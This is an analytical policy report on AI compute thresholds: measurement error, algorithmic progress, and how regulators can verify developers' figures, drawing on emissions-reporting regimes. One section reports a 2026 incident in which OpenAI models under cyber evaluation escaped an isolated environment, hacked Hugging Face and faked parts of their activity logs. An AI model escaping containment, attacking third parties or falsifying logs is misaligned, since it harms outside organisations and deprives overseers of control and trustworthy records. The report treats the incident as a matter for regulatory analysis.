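The table shows how many models the rule would miss if there were 50 models per factor of ten. A threefold gap means 90% of models have a capability within a factor of three of the level expected from their compute.

| Proxy gap | Perfect measurement | 30% noise | Threefold noise | 30% noise and every figure halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
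| Threefold | 6 | 6 | 8 | 16 |
| Tenfold | 12 | 12 | 13 | 21 |

The objection holds for small random errors. With a threefold proxy gap, replacing estimates that meet the European Commission's margin with perfect ones would make almost no difference. Even threefold random error in the estimates adds only two missed cases, compared with six when compute is a perfect guide to capability.

Biased estimates matter even if compute is a weak guide to capability. If every developer reports half the true figure, the rule misses 10 more models with a threefold gap and 9 more with a tenfold gap. A weak proxy misplaces models in both directions, so it doesn't offset an error that lowers every reported figure.

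### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

Compute also increasingly understates capability, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, cites research finding that better algorithms for language models are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a given amount of compute can achieve what would have taken 30% more about three and a half months earlier. A fixed threshold therefore drifts relative to capability by the Commission's whole 30% margin of error three or four times a year.

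The nine-month figure is several years old, and the pace may have changed. METR estimates that Anthropic's overall progress has roughly doubled in speed. If algorithmic progress has sped up by the same factor, the doubling time would now be about four and a half months.

| Time for algorithms to double the value of compute | Gain per year | Time to drift by a factor of 1.3 | Time to drift by a factor of ten |
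|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 6.3 times | 1.7 months | 15 months |
| 9 months | 2.5 times | 3.4 months | 30 months |
| 18 months | 1.6 times | 6.8 months | 5 years |

The EU adopted its 10^25 FLOP threshold in June 2024, thirty months ago. On the middle estimate, a developer could now use 10^24 FLOP to match a model that needed 10^25 then. With 50 models per factor of ten in compute, even one year of this decline moves 20 models from above the threshold to below it, more than if every developer reported half its compute.

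These conversions are rough because researchers measure algorithmic progress largely by how well models predict text. According to the article, such technical scores improve much more smoothly with compute than real-world abilities do. A new training method might halve the compute needed for good prose but barely reduce the amount needed for hacking.

At the same time, the compute used in the largest training runs grew four to five times a year up to May 2024, according to the article. At that rate, the frontier would move from 10^25 to 10^26 in about a year and a half. A fixed threshold can therefore miss more and more models that have reached a given level of danger, while covering more and more that are well behind the leaders. Which problem matters depends on whether the law targets dangerous models or the most advanced ones.

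### What Anthropic disclosed

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He added that outsiders tend to overestimate Anthropic's compute. If he is right, the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws misses some of the most capable models.

Anthropic is still covered as a company if it has trained even one model above 10^26 operations. But California's duties to publish a transparency report and to report serious incidents apply only to models above that threshold, so neither would apply to a frontier model below it.

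McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and did not say what he had counted, and the choice of accounting rules can change a total nearly sixfold. A model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train might pass 10^26 once the total included reinforcement learning and the generation of private training data. So his statement is good evidence that some frontier models took less compute than people assumed, but weak evidence that they fall below the legal threshold.

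Anthropic also has a stake, since it wants Congress to adopt a lower threshold, and low totals for its own models support that case. But the lower threshold would bring more of its models under the rules.

### Computation outside the training total

The computation a finished model uses to reason for longer or retry a problem does not count as training compute. The hypothetical model used earlier took 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and uses 40 billion parameters for each token. Writing a thousand-token answer takes it about 8 × 10^13 FLOP, and working through a million tokens takes about 8 × 10^16, a thousand times more. The extra computation may produce a far better answer, but it does not change the model's legal status.

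A law could count this computation too, but it is unclear how. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one, so a model uses as much computation in service as in training once it has generated three times as many tokens as it was trained on, which is 30 trillion for the model above. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that widely used models can eventually exceed their training compute by several orders of magnitude. But a cumulative total mostly measures how much a model is used. The computation used on a single task matters more for capability, and the user can change it from one request to the next.

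Distillation also weakens the link between compute and capability. Suppose a company trains a parent model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and then uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a successor on the parent's answers. The successor may have much of the parent's ability with a tenth of the recorded compute. The company is still a frontier developer under California law because of the parent. If a different company buys the answers and trains the successor, that company has no model above the threshold and may have no duties. More accurate measurement would not help, because both companies' figures are already correct.

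### Whether the line should be 10^25 or 10^26

Anthropic has proposed 10^25 FLOP as the federal threshold for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30 that this cutoff would burden smaller firms, while richer laboratories could absorb the cost. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, the proposed threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models.

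McCandlish's statement makes that gap look smaller, because a frontier model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP used less than ten times the compute of Anthropic's proposed threshold. If lawmakers set the threshold by the largest known training runs, it would not cover that model.

Sacks has a stronger point about cost. At the rental price and utilisation used earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, compared with $140 million for 10^26. Many more companies can afford the smaller sum, and the price of computing keeps falling. However, the rule could spare most of them if it also set a minimum revenue or spending for developers. A start-up with a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would then have light duties or none. Whether the proposal harms small firms therefore depends at least as much on how the law defines "large" as on the compute threshold.

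Some defenders of compute thresholds accept that compute is a poor measure of risk and want to use it only to decide which models to examine. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after Newsom's veto, proposes two stages. Developers would test every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities, and the government would base any restrictions on the results. Without a first filter, developers would have to run expensive tests on thousands of models that are almost certainly not dangerous in these ways. The article argues that alternatives such as the number of users or the money spent track performance even less well, and that some are available only after release.

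This defence works well for models above the threshold. A harmless one has to undergo some testing but then faces no further requirements, so lawmakers can reasonably set the threshold low. The defence is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, since nobody has to test them. The article assumed that new abilities would appear first in the models trained with the most compute, and pointed out that the leading models of the time had similar abilities and had used similar amounts of training compute. V3 appeared within months and weakened that assumption, as McCandlish's statement does now.

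An article in Transformer foresaw part of this difficulty. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, had already suggested that training compute might become less important, and the article proposed also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or to run the model. It also mentioned a clause from some versions of SB 1047, which it called "a bit of a fudge", that would cover any model about as capable as those above the compute threshold. Applying that clause would require capability tests, which have large error bars.

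California's legislature moved in the opposite direction in 2025. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, late amendments excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to make adjustments by regulation. These changes made the law more dependent on the threshold and made the threshold harder to change.

### Was the compute line to blame in the Hugging Face case?

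In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this to California. McCandlish says that California, in a later review, blamed the law's reliance on a compute threshold. If so, the case would be a real example of the proxy gap between compute and capability.

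State officials gave a different reason at the time. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, referring to the seriousness of the incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty to report covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the hack began during internal evaluations of the models' cyber abilities.

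The exclusion may be narrower than these reports suggest. In the statute, it applies to only one type of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. Such deception is not reportable if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking, but according to Mission Local the models also faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply, though the state would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A different compute figure would not resolve this dispute, because it is about what counts as an incident.

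Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, believes that SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered the hack. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 53 and added a cost condition. If he is right, something other than the compute threshold kept the hack out of SB 53.

At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said that none of the frontier companies met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. Mission Local took her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident, but she could also have meant the compute threshold. If she did, xAI's Grok 4 is a likely counterexample, because Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million chip-hours implies about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

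The review McCandlish cites is *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state's Government Operations Agency produced in November with advice from four outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a summary by the governor's office, calls for wider incident reporting, mandatory independent oversight and baseline standards for all AI companies. Most safety incidents would have to be reported to the state within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). The compute threshold does not appear in the summary or in the longer list of recommendations in Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story.

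Standards for all AI companies would make the compute threshold less important, so McCandlish's description may fit part of the report's reasoning. But it conflicts with what officials told the legislature about why the hack went unreported, and the officials' account is more convincing because it matches the statute.

The threshold could still matter in a future case. SB 53 requires reports only about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a frontier model of the kind McCandlish describes escaped from its developer and injured someone, the developer might not have to report it to the state, however broadly the legislature had defined an incident.

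### What accuracy still buys

A compute threshold should treat identical models the same way, even if compute is a weak guide to danger. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and two companies use the same methods to train models with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP each. One reports the true figure, while the other forgets to count a stage of reinforcement learning and reports 9 × 10^24. Compute is an equally weak proxy for both models, but because of the counting error, only the company that reported accurately bears the costs of compliance.

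Tolerance for error also lets developers get below the threshold by choosing a convenient estimation method, whereas training more efficiently at least requires them to change how they build the model. If officials accepted any figure within a factor of three, a developer at 2.9 × 10^25 could report just under 10^25 without breaking the rules. With the Commission's margin, a developer could do this only up to 1.3 × 10^25.

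Regulators also need accurate compute figures to find out how weak a guide to capability compute has become. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and the state must review the law's definitions every year. To decide how far to move the threshold, officials could compare pairs of equally capable models trained a year apart and see how much the compute had fallen. If capability for a given amount of compute varies threefold between developers, officials would need about twice as many pairs to measure the trend equally well when compute estimates have threefold errors as when they have 30% errors. California does not currently collect training compute totals. Its November report recommends that developers disclose the compute they use to automate AI research, according to Lost Coast Outpost, but that is a different quantity.

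A constant bias would do little harm to such comparisons, because the ratio between two years would still be right if every developer reported half its compute in both. The comparisons would be much more misleading if the bias changed, for example because developers moved a growing share of their work into reinforcement learning or synthetic data and left it out of their totals. Reported compute would then fall as if algorithms had improved, and officials might lower the threshold to match an efficiency gain that was partly an accounting change. McCandlish's statement raises the same problem, because without an itemised total nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the low compute figure comes from better methods and how much from what the company chose to count.

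## How well can outsiders check a developer's figure?

People outside Anthropic cannot easily check McCandlish's statement, because neither the AI Act nor California's law requires developers to publish their training compute. Few developers publish it voluntarily, so the public has to rely on estimates for most leading models. DeepSeek was the only developer to disclose it among the makers of reasoning models that Erben and colleagues considered in 2025.

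### What public information can show

Epoch AI maintains a database of AI models and fills in missing compute totals where it can. According to *Estimation*, its methods guide, it prefers to count operations from the model's size and training data. If the developer has revealed only its hardware use, Epoch AI multiplies the chip time by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation, typically 30% to 50% for large runs. For example, OpenAI said that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 chip-days to train. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 50% utilisation, the total would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP.

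When a developer reveals very little, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then uses the curve to find how much compute a typical model would need to reach the same score. This overestimates the compute of an unusually efficient developer. DeepSeek's V3 performed about as well as Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the compute, so a curve fitted to models like Llama could put V3's total roughly ten times too high. Epoch AI suggests comparing only models of similar efficiency, but outsiders may not know how efficient a secretive developer is.

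Epoch AI gives each entry a confidence grade, which stands for a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. That leaves a 5% chance that the true value is below the range. The table shows how high an estimate must be to give 95% confidence that a model is above a threshold, if nothing else is known about the model.

| Grade | 90% range | Estimate needed to show more than 10^25 FLOP | Estimate needed to show more than 10^26 FLOP |
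|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^27 |

GPT-4's entry is graded Speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. The Confident grade includes totals that developers published themselves, so some of those entries are accurate to well within a factor of three.

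An estimate's accuracy grade can determine whether it shows that a developer passed a threshold. The chip-hours that Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4 imply about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is enough to show with 95% confidence that xAI passed California's threshold if the estimate is accurate to within a factor of three, but not if it is accurate only to within a factor of ten.

Outside estimates may also measure a slightly different quantity from the one the law uses. Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately, while California and the European Commission include it in the total. A developer could therefore reject an outside estimate without disputing any fact about the training run.

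Public estimates are too rough to establish a violation unless the model is far above the threshold, but they can easily justify asking the developer for its own calculation. Asking takes little effort, and even if an estimate graded Likely is a third of the threshold, there is still about a 22% chance that the true total is above it. However, some models may have no public estimate. Epoch AI warns that models with less compute are less likely to have public documentation, so outsiders will know less about models near a fixed threshold as the frontier moves past it.

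### Which records should agree

Officials with access to a developer's records can compare its reported training compute with other quantities, such as training time and energy consumption. According to Erben and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document all three, along with the model's design, and the Commission can request the documents. Erben and colleagues also recommend that providers include their chip counts, expected utilisation, and shortest and longest planned training times when they notify the Commission, so that officials can redo the calculation.

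| Record | Who usually holds it | What it can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours in job logs | Developer | Amount of hardware used | Every figure based on the same log has the same omissions |
| Electricity readings | Utility or data-centre operator | Chip-hours | Include other work in the building |
| Cloud bills | Cloud provider | Chip-hours | Include the customer's other work |
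| Parameters and tokens | Developer | Operations needed for training | May leave out reinforcement learning and synthetic data |
| Financial accounts | Developer, with an outside auditor | Total spending on computing | Cover the whole company |

Developers usually calculate utilisation from the model's parameters and tokens, and the hardware and architecture methods are then not independent checks. To make them independent, an inspector has to get utilisation from another source, such as comparable training runs. If utilisation is within Epoch AI's typical range of 30% to 50%, an inspector who assumes 39% will be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value.

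Electricity use is a more independent check on chip-hours, especially if the reading comes from the utility. To estimate power draw, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.82 to include the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building. An H100 chip, rated at 700 watts, therefore accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts. Llama's 30.84 million chip-hours would have used about 42 million kilowatt-hours at full power. But if the equipment drew only 80% of that on average, the meter would show 34 million, and an inspector who assumed full power would underestimate the chip-hours by a fifth.

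The AI Act accepts "known or estimated" energy consumption. If a developer estimates its energy use from its own chip-hours, outsiders can't use the energy figure to check those chip-hours.

Electrical measurements may eventually show what a chip is doing as well as how long it runs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the current flowing into a chip matches the work its operator has declared. The check requires a clean recording of that type of work for comparison.

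A developer's financial accounts record its cloud bills, so the two are not independent evidence. Both also cover far more than one model, and final training runs can be a small share of research compute, so outsiders can't infer much about the size of a single run from total spending.

An inspector can use electricity readings and cloud bills to check only the chip-hours, even when the two come from different companies. The inspector converts those hours into FLOP using the same peak speed and utilisation in each case, so a mistake in either figure would affect both totals equally. It is better to compare the total calculated from parameters and tokens with one based on an outside party's chip-hours and a separate estimate of utilisation.

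### How large a gap should raise an alarm?

Honest estimates also differ, so an inspector has to decide how large a difference to investigate. Suppose that two independent estimates each have a standard deviation of 0.14 in natural logarithms. This is 0.061 on the base-10 scale used earlier, or slightly more than the "30% noise" in the earlier examples. Because both estimates contribute error, the standard deviation of the difference is √2 times as large. Honest estimates will then differ by more than a factor of

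e^(1.96 × √2 × 0.14) ≈ 1.47

only 5% of the time.

If the inspector investigates every gap larger than that, a developer that under-reports by a third will face investigation about half the time, and one that under-reports by half about 94% of the time. A developer that under-reports by 10% would face investigation 8% of the time, hardly more often than one that reports honestly.

A regulator worried only about missed cases can ignore reports higher than the check. It could then investigate any report more than a factor of 1.39 below the check, with the same 5% rate of false alarms. This raises the detection rates to about 66% when a developer under-reports by a third and 97% when it under-reports by half.

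These rates assume that the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale and that the inspector knows their typical size. The two estimates must also be independent and use the same definition of training compute, and neither can have a bias of its own. If they share three-quarters of their error variance, honest figures will usually agree to within 21%, although each may be about 30% from the truth. If both leave out the same training stage, the test will not detect the omission.

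The test is much weaker when the second estimate is less accurate. The next table assumes that, apart from the under-reporting, the developer's figure has the same small error as before.

| Accuracy of the second estimate | Gap that only 5% of honest reports exceed | Detected if the developer reports two-thirds of the total | Detected if it reports half | Detected if it reports a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
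| Same as the developer's | 1.47 times | 54% | 94% | almost 100% |
| Within a factor of 3 | 3.8 times | 9% | 17% | 92% |
| Within a factor of 10 | 16 times | 6% | 8% | 37% |
| Within a factor of 31 | 60 times | 5% | 6% | 20% |

The last three rows match Epoch AI's grades. An outside estimate with one of these grades can reveal that a developer's reported figure is very far off, but it is almost useless for detecting a figure that is half the true one.

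Even with more detailed information, a cutoff of 1.47 may be too strict for now. The hardware and architecture estimates for the 23 models that Erben and colleagues studied differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If such gaps follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 5% of pairs of honest estimates would differ by a factor of more than about 2.3. With a cutoff of 2.3, the test would detect a halved figure only about 38% of the time. Developers could probably narrow the gap by using their own records, since those 23 comparisons relied on published details.

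Erben and colleagues suggest a much higher cutoff, treating estimates more than ten times apart as evidence of non-compliance. They note that honest estimates from the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two. A tenfold cutoff would produce very few false accusations, but it would almost never detect a developer that reported half its compute. A regulator could ask for an explanation when the gap is about twofold and treat a tenfold gap as evidence in itself.

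A gap large enough to be flagged doesn't prove the developer did anything wrong. Suppose 100 developers file reports and 10 report half the true total. With the cutoff of 1.47, the test flags about nine of those 10, but also four or five of the 90 honest developers. If only two had halved their figures, most of the flagged reports would be honest.

Erben and colleagues also warn that comparing a developer's figures with one another cannot detect fraud, because the developer supplies all of them. The detection rates above apply to careless errors, and to false reports that are checked against a figure from someone the developer does not control.

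### Reports from cloud providers

Many developers rent their computing power, so another company already has records of how much they used. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud providers act as intermediaries between developers and the government, much as banks do when they keep records and check identities to prevent money laundering. This would be third-party reporting, like employers reporting wages to tax authorities.

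To bill customers and monitor performance, cloud providers need data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably use this data to determine what type of work a customer was doing and how much compute it took, without reading the customer's code or data. Tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them, running together for weeks, suggest a large training run. Learning more, such as what data the customer trained on, would currently require direct access to the customer's code and data.

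According to Erben and colleagues, a provider can estimate how much compute a customer used by multiplying the chips' peak speed by the time they were available and an assumed utilisation, or it can get a better estimate from measurements of data traffic. Both estimates are only upper bounds on the size of a training run, because the customer may have used the same chips for experiments or to serve its own users.

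An upper bound can still be enough to show that a small developer stayed below a threshold. At 60% utilisation and 16-bit precision, it takes about 4.7 million H100-hours to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If all of a developer's bills add up to only 3 million hours, it cannot have trained a model above the threshold at that precision. With 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, about 2.3 million hours would be enough. A bill for 20 million hours proves much less, because most of those hours might have gone on other work.

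About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments or the power to enforce EU law abroad. Erben and colleagues suggest starting with a voluntary system in which developers ask their cloud providers for data to support their reports. This would suit a developer that wants to prove it is just below the threshold, but a developer that is hiding something would have no reason to ask for the data.

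Cloud reports are least useful for the largest developers, because some of them own their data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the companies that do. A report from a developer's own cloud division is not really third-party reporting. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to these internal providers, so that a company could not avoid record-keeping by treating the computing as in-house. This would produce better records, but the government would still depend on the developer to report truthfully. To get independent evidence, it would have to ask companies that sell the developer chips or electricity, or send in an auditor.

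### Training runs that nobody declares

All these checks start from a figure a developer has reported. Erben and colleagues treat unreported models as a separate problem, because officials must first find out who could have trained one.

Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers to identify their largest customers and keeping a map of large computing clusters and their owners. Officials could build the map from public announcements, mandatory reports and chip makers' records of large sales. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. Satellite images and energy tracking could reveal undeclared clusters, but Erben and colleagues consider such monitoring intrusive and would use it only as a last resort, for high-risk companies suspected of persistent fraud.

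A map of clusters shows who could train a large model, but not who has. Meta, for example, announced that it was buying 350,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these chips would perform 10^25 operations in about 20 hours and 10^26 in just over eight days. Hardware hardly limits how many models a company of this size could train above either threshold.

Two other methods could help detect both undeclared models and false totals. Officials could estimate compute from benchmark scores, which Erben and colleagues suggest for spot checks on models reported as clearly below the threshold. V3 would have failed such a check despite an accurate report, so a high score should lead only to further questions. Officials could also encourage whistleblowers, whom EU law already protects from retaliation. An employee may know that a report omits a training stage even when all the records given to the regulator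 are consistent with one another.

Special hardware would give the strongest assurance. Chips could log their own activity for regulators to inspect, and officials could track where the chips go from the factory. Erben and colleagues say the technology is not yet available and using it everywhere would take a worldwide effort. However, the United Nations (2025) lists two simpler facts, the amount and allocation of computing power, among the things inspectors can verify now or in the near future.

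### Auditing how a company uses its chips

In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project proposed that auditors verify how AI companies divide their computing power among uses. The group wants companies to slow the development of more capable AI, and a company that claims to be doing so needs a way to prove it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that auditors would have to establish that the computing they can see follows the claimed division and that the company is not using any they can't see. This resembles Erben and colleagues' distinction between declared and undeclared training runs.

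*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a system in which a company would log every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log would also record the code and data and link to any further jobs they started. The company would convert different chips into a common unit and use AI and human reviewers to classify the jobs, mainly by whether they help make AI more capable. In one example, 64% of a company's compute goes on research that helps make AI more capable, 4% on other research and 19% on serving customers, while 7% is idle.

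The company would publish the results regularly, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as not improving capabilities. Each project's chance of selection would be proportional to the compute it used.

This kind of sampling can reliably detect widespread misclassification. If 10% of the compute in that category belonged to misclassified projects, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. At 2%, the chance would fall to 45%. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every misclassified project they see. The sample also covers only jobs in the log, so it can't be used to settle Lifland's other question of whether the company has computing power that the auditor doesn't know about.

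Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to mislead the auditor. They base this figure on their own reasoning about how well the measures would work, not on a trial. They say the basic system without these measures is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly because the matter was urgent and are "not very confident in any given detail".

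Even if the 6% figure is right, it describes how a company divides its chip-hours, not how many FLOP it used to train a particular model. In two weeks, 350,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 1.7 × 10^26 operations. An error of 6% of that total would be about 10^25 operations, enough to train a model at the European threshold. An audit could therefore be accurate enough to verify a slowdown across the company but still miss a model that the AI Act covers.

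The job log would be more useful for a threshold rule than the published percentages. An auditor could add up the chip-hours of every job that contributed to one model, including reinforcement learning and the generation of private training data. An error of 6% in that sum would matter much less than the uncertainty about utilisation. The auditor could reduce that uncertainty by measuring how fast the chips worked on a sample of the jobs, but would still need a legal definition of which jobs count as training.

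## What does emissions reporting show about self-reported measurements?

Power plants and factories have reported their own pollution for decades, and governments have often been able to compare the reports with better measurements. An AI developer adding up chip-hours is in a similar position to a power company adding up tonnes of coal, because each works from its own records and has an incentive to report a lower total. The laws behind two emissions systems, one European and one American, specify how much error a report may contain and what happens when the measurement is poor.

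### Tighter limits for larger emitters

Under the EU Emissions Trading System, thousands of industrial sites must hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, so reporting errors change how many allowances they owe. Most sites calculate their emissions by multiplying the amount of fuel they burn by its energy content and the carbon dioxide released per unit of energy. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) sets four tiers of permitted uncertainty in the amount of fuel: 7.5%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.5%. These limits apply to the year's total at 95% confidence and cover both systematic and random error. The limits for gas burned off in flares are looser, from 17.5% to 7.5%.

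Sites that emit more than 50,000 tonnes a year must normally meet the highest tier for all but their smallest fuel streams. Smaller sites can use lower tiers, and those below 25,000 tonnes can use the lowest without justifying it. A site that goes just above a size limit in a single year may keep its existing monitoring plan if it shows that it had not crossed the limit in the previous five years and will not do so again.

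An operator can also ask for a lower tier because of cost, and the regulation sets a formula for deciding whether the cost is unreasonable. The yearly benefit of better measurement is the reduction in uncertainty, multiplied by the annual emissions and by €80 per tonne. Suppose a plant emits a million tonnes a year from coal that it weighs to within 2.5%. Improving that to 1.5% would be worth 1% × 1,000,000 × €80, or €800,000 a year, so the regulator can insist on better scales unless they would cost more than that. For a fuel that produces 20,000 tonnes a year, the same improvement would be worth €16,000.

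The Commission allows a 30% margin of error for training compute, 20 times the 1.5% allowed for fuel measurements in the top tier of emissions reporting. Most emitters also have to submit an uncertainty assessment, while AI providers judge their own accuracy.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) is intended to reduce the trading system's administrative burden, but it would amend the directive that established the system, not the regulation that contains the tiers.

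An accredited verifier then checks each site's annual report. EU rules require verifiers to trace figures back to the original records, compare them with outside data and redo calculations (EUR-Lex, 2025). Verifiers also visit the site, partly to check that the report hasn't left out a source of emissions, which would be equivalent to an AI developer forgetting a training stage.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) sets a materiality level, the size at which uncorrected mistakes normally count as serious. Verifiers do not count the permitted measurement uncertainty as a mistake. The level is 5% of reported emissions for sites that emit up to 500,000 tonnes, and 2% for larger ones. A site that reports 400,000 tonnes reaches it at 20,000 tonnes of error, while one that reports 600,000 tonnes reaches it at 12,000.

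The operator must correct every mistake the verifier points out, even those below the materiality limit. Verifiers may also treat an uncorrected error below the limit as material because of its nature. By contrast, the Commission's AI guidelines do not distinguish unavoidable uncertainty from mistakes that a developer could correct, so a provider could use the 30% margin to cover an omission it knows about.

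### Making poor data expensive

In the United States, a set of federal rules known as Part 75 covers power plants in the Acid Rain Program, which limits sulphur dioxide, and in several other pollution programmes. Most coal plants have monitors in their smokestacks that record emissions every hour. Once or twice a year, testers measure the same gas with a reference method, in at least nine runs, and calculate the monitor's relative accuracy:

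RA = (|d| + |c|) / R × 100%

Here d is the average difference between the two sets of readings, c is a 95% margin for the random scatter in that average, and R is the average reference reading. The result generally has to be 10% or less for sulphur dioxide. A plant that gets 7.5% or less needs one test a year instead of two.

Part 75 deals with bias separately. Suppose the monitor reads 97 on average when the reference method gives 100, and the margin for scatter, c, is 2. The relative accuracy is 5%, so the monitor passes. But the average difference of 3 is larger than c, so the monitor counts as biased low, and the plant must multiply its later readings by about 1.03. The rules allow no matching reduction for a monitor that reads too high, though the plant can repair it.

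When a monitor fails, the plant has to fill the gap with substitute values. Under the rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, plants whose sulphur dioxide monitors work at least 95% of the time fill a gap of up to 24 hours with the average of the hour before and the hour after. For a longer gap, they use that average or a value near the top of their recent readings, whichever is higher. The rules are stricter for less reliable monitors.

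| Share of operating hours with valid data | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours before and after | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher |
| 80% to 90% | Highest of the last 720 valid hours | The same |
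| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could produce | The same |

A plant with no earlier valid data must also use the highest possible concentration, according to J. J. Keller's *Initial missing data procedures*, a reprint of part of the rules. Europe has a simpler rule for sites that measure gas in the stack, which replace a missing concentration with the average plus twice the standard deviation. If readings average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, each missing hour counts as 130.

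These substitutes are deliberately biased, so they make an individual report less accurate. But they prevent an operator from saving money by letting its monitor break down during the dirtiest hours, and they give it a reason to pay for repairs.

### Who pays the auditor?

European emitters choose and pay their own verifiers, and Illinois will similarly require large AI developers to hire their own auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of changing this arrangement through a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India.

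Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire a firm for a yearly audit based on three visits. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements.

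The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges visited unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

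Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated the measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The results for airborne particles, which had a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, differed greatly from the auditors' reports.

| Particle readings at plants under the old system | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |
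| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |

Bunching is an unusual cluster of reported values just below a threshold. It can occur without fraud, since plants might cut emissions just enough to comply, or officials might have set the limit at a level that most plants could barely meet. The repeat measurements ruled out both explanations, because the true readings did not cluster just below the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

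The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants where they had been assigned at random, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the new system. Some false reporting remained, as auditors under the new system still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

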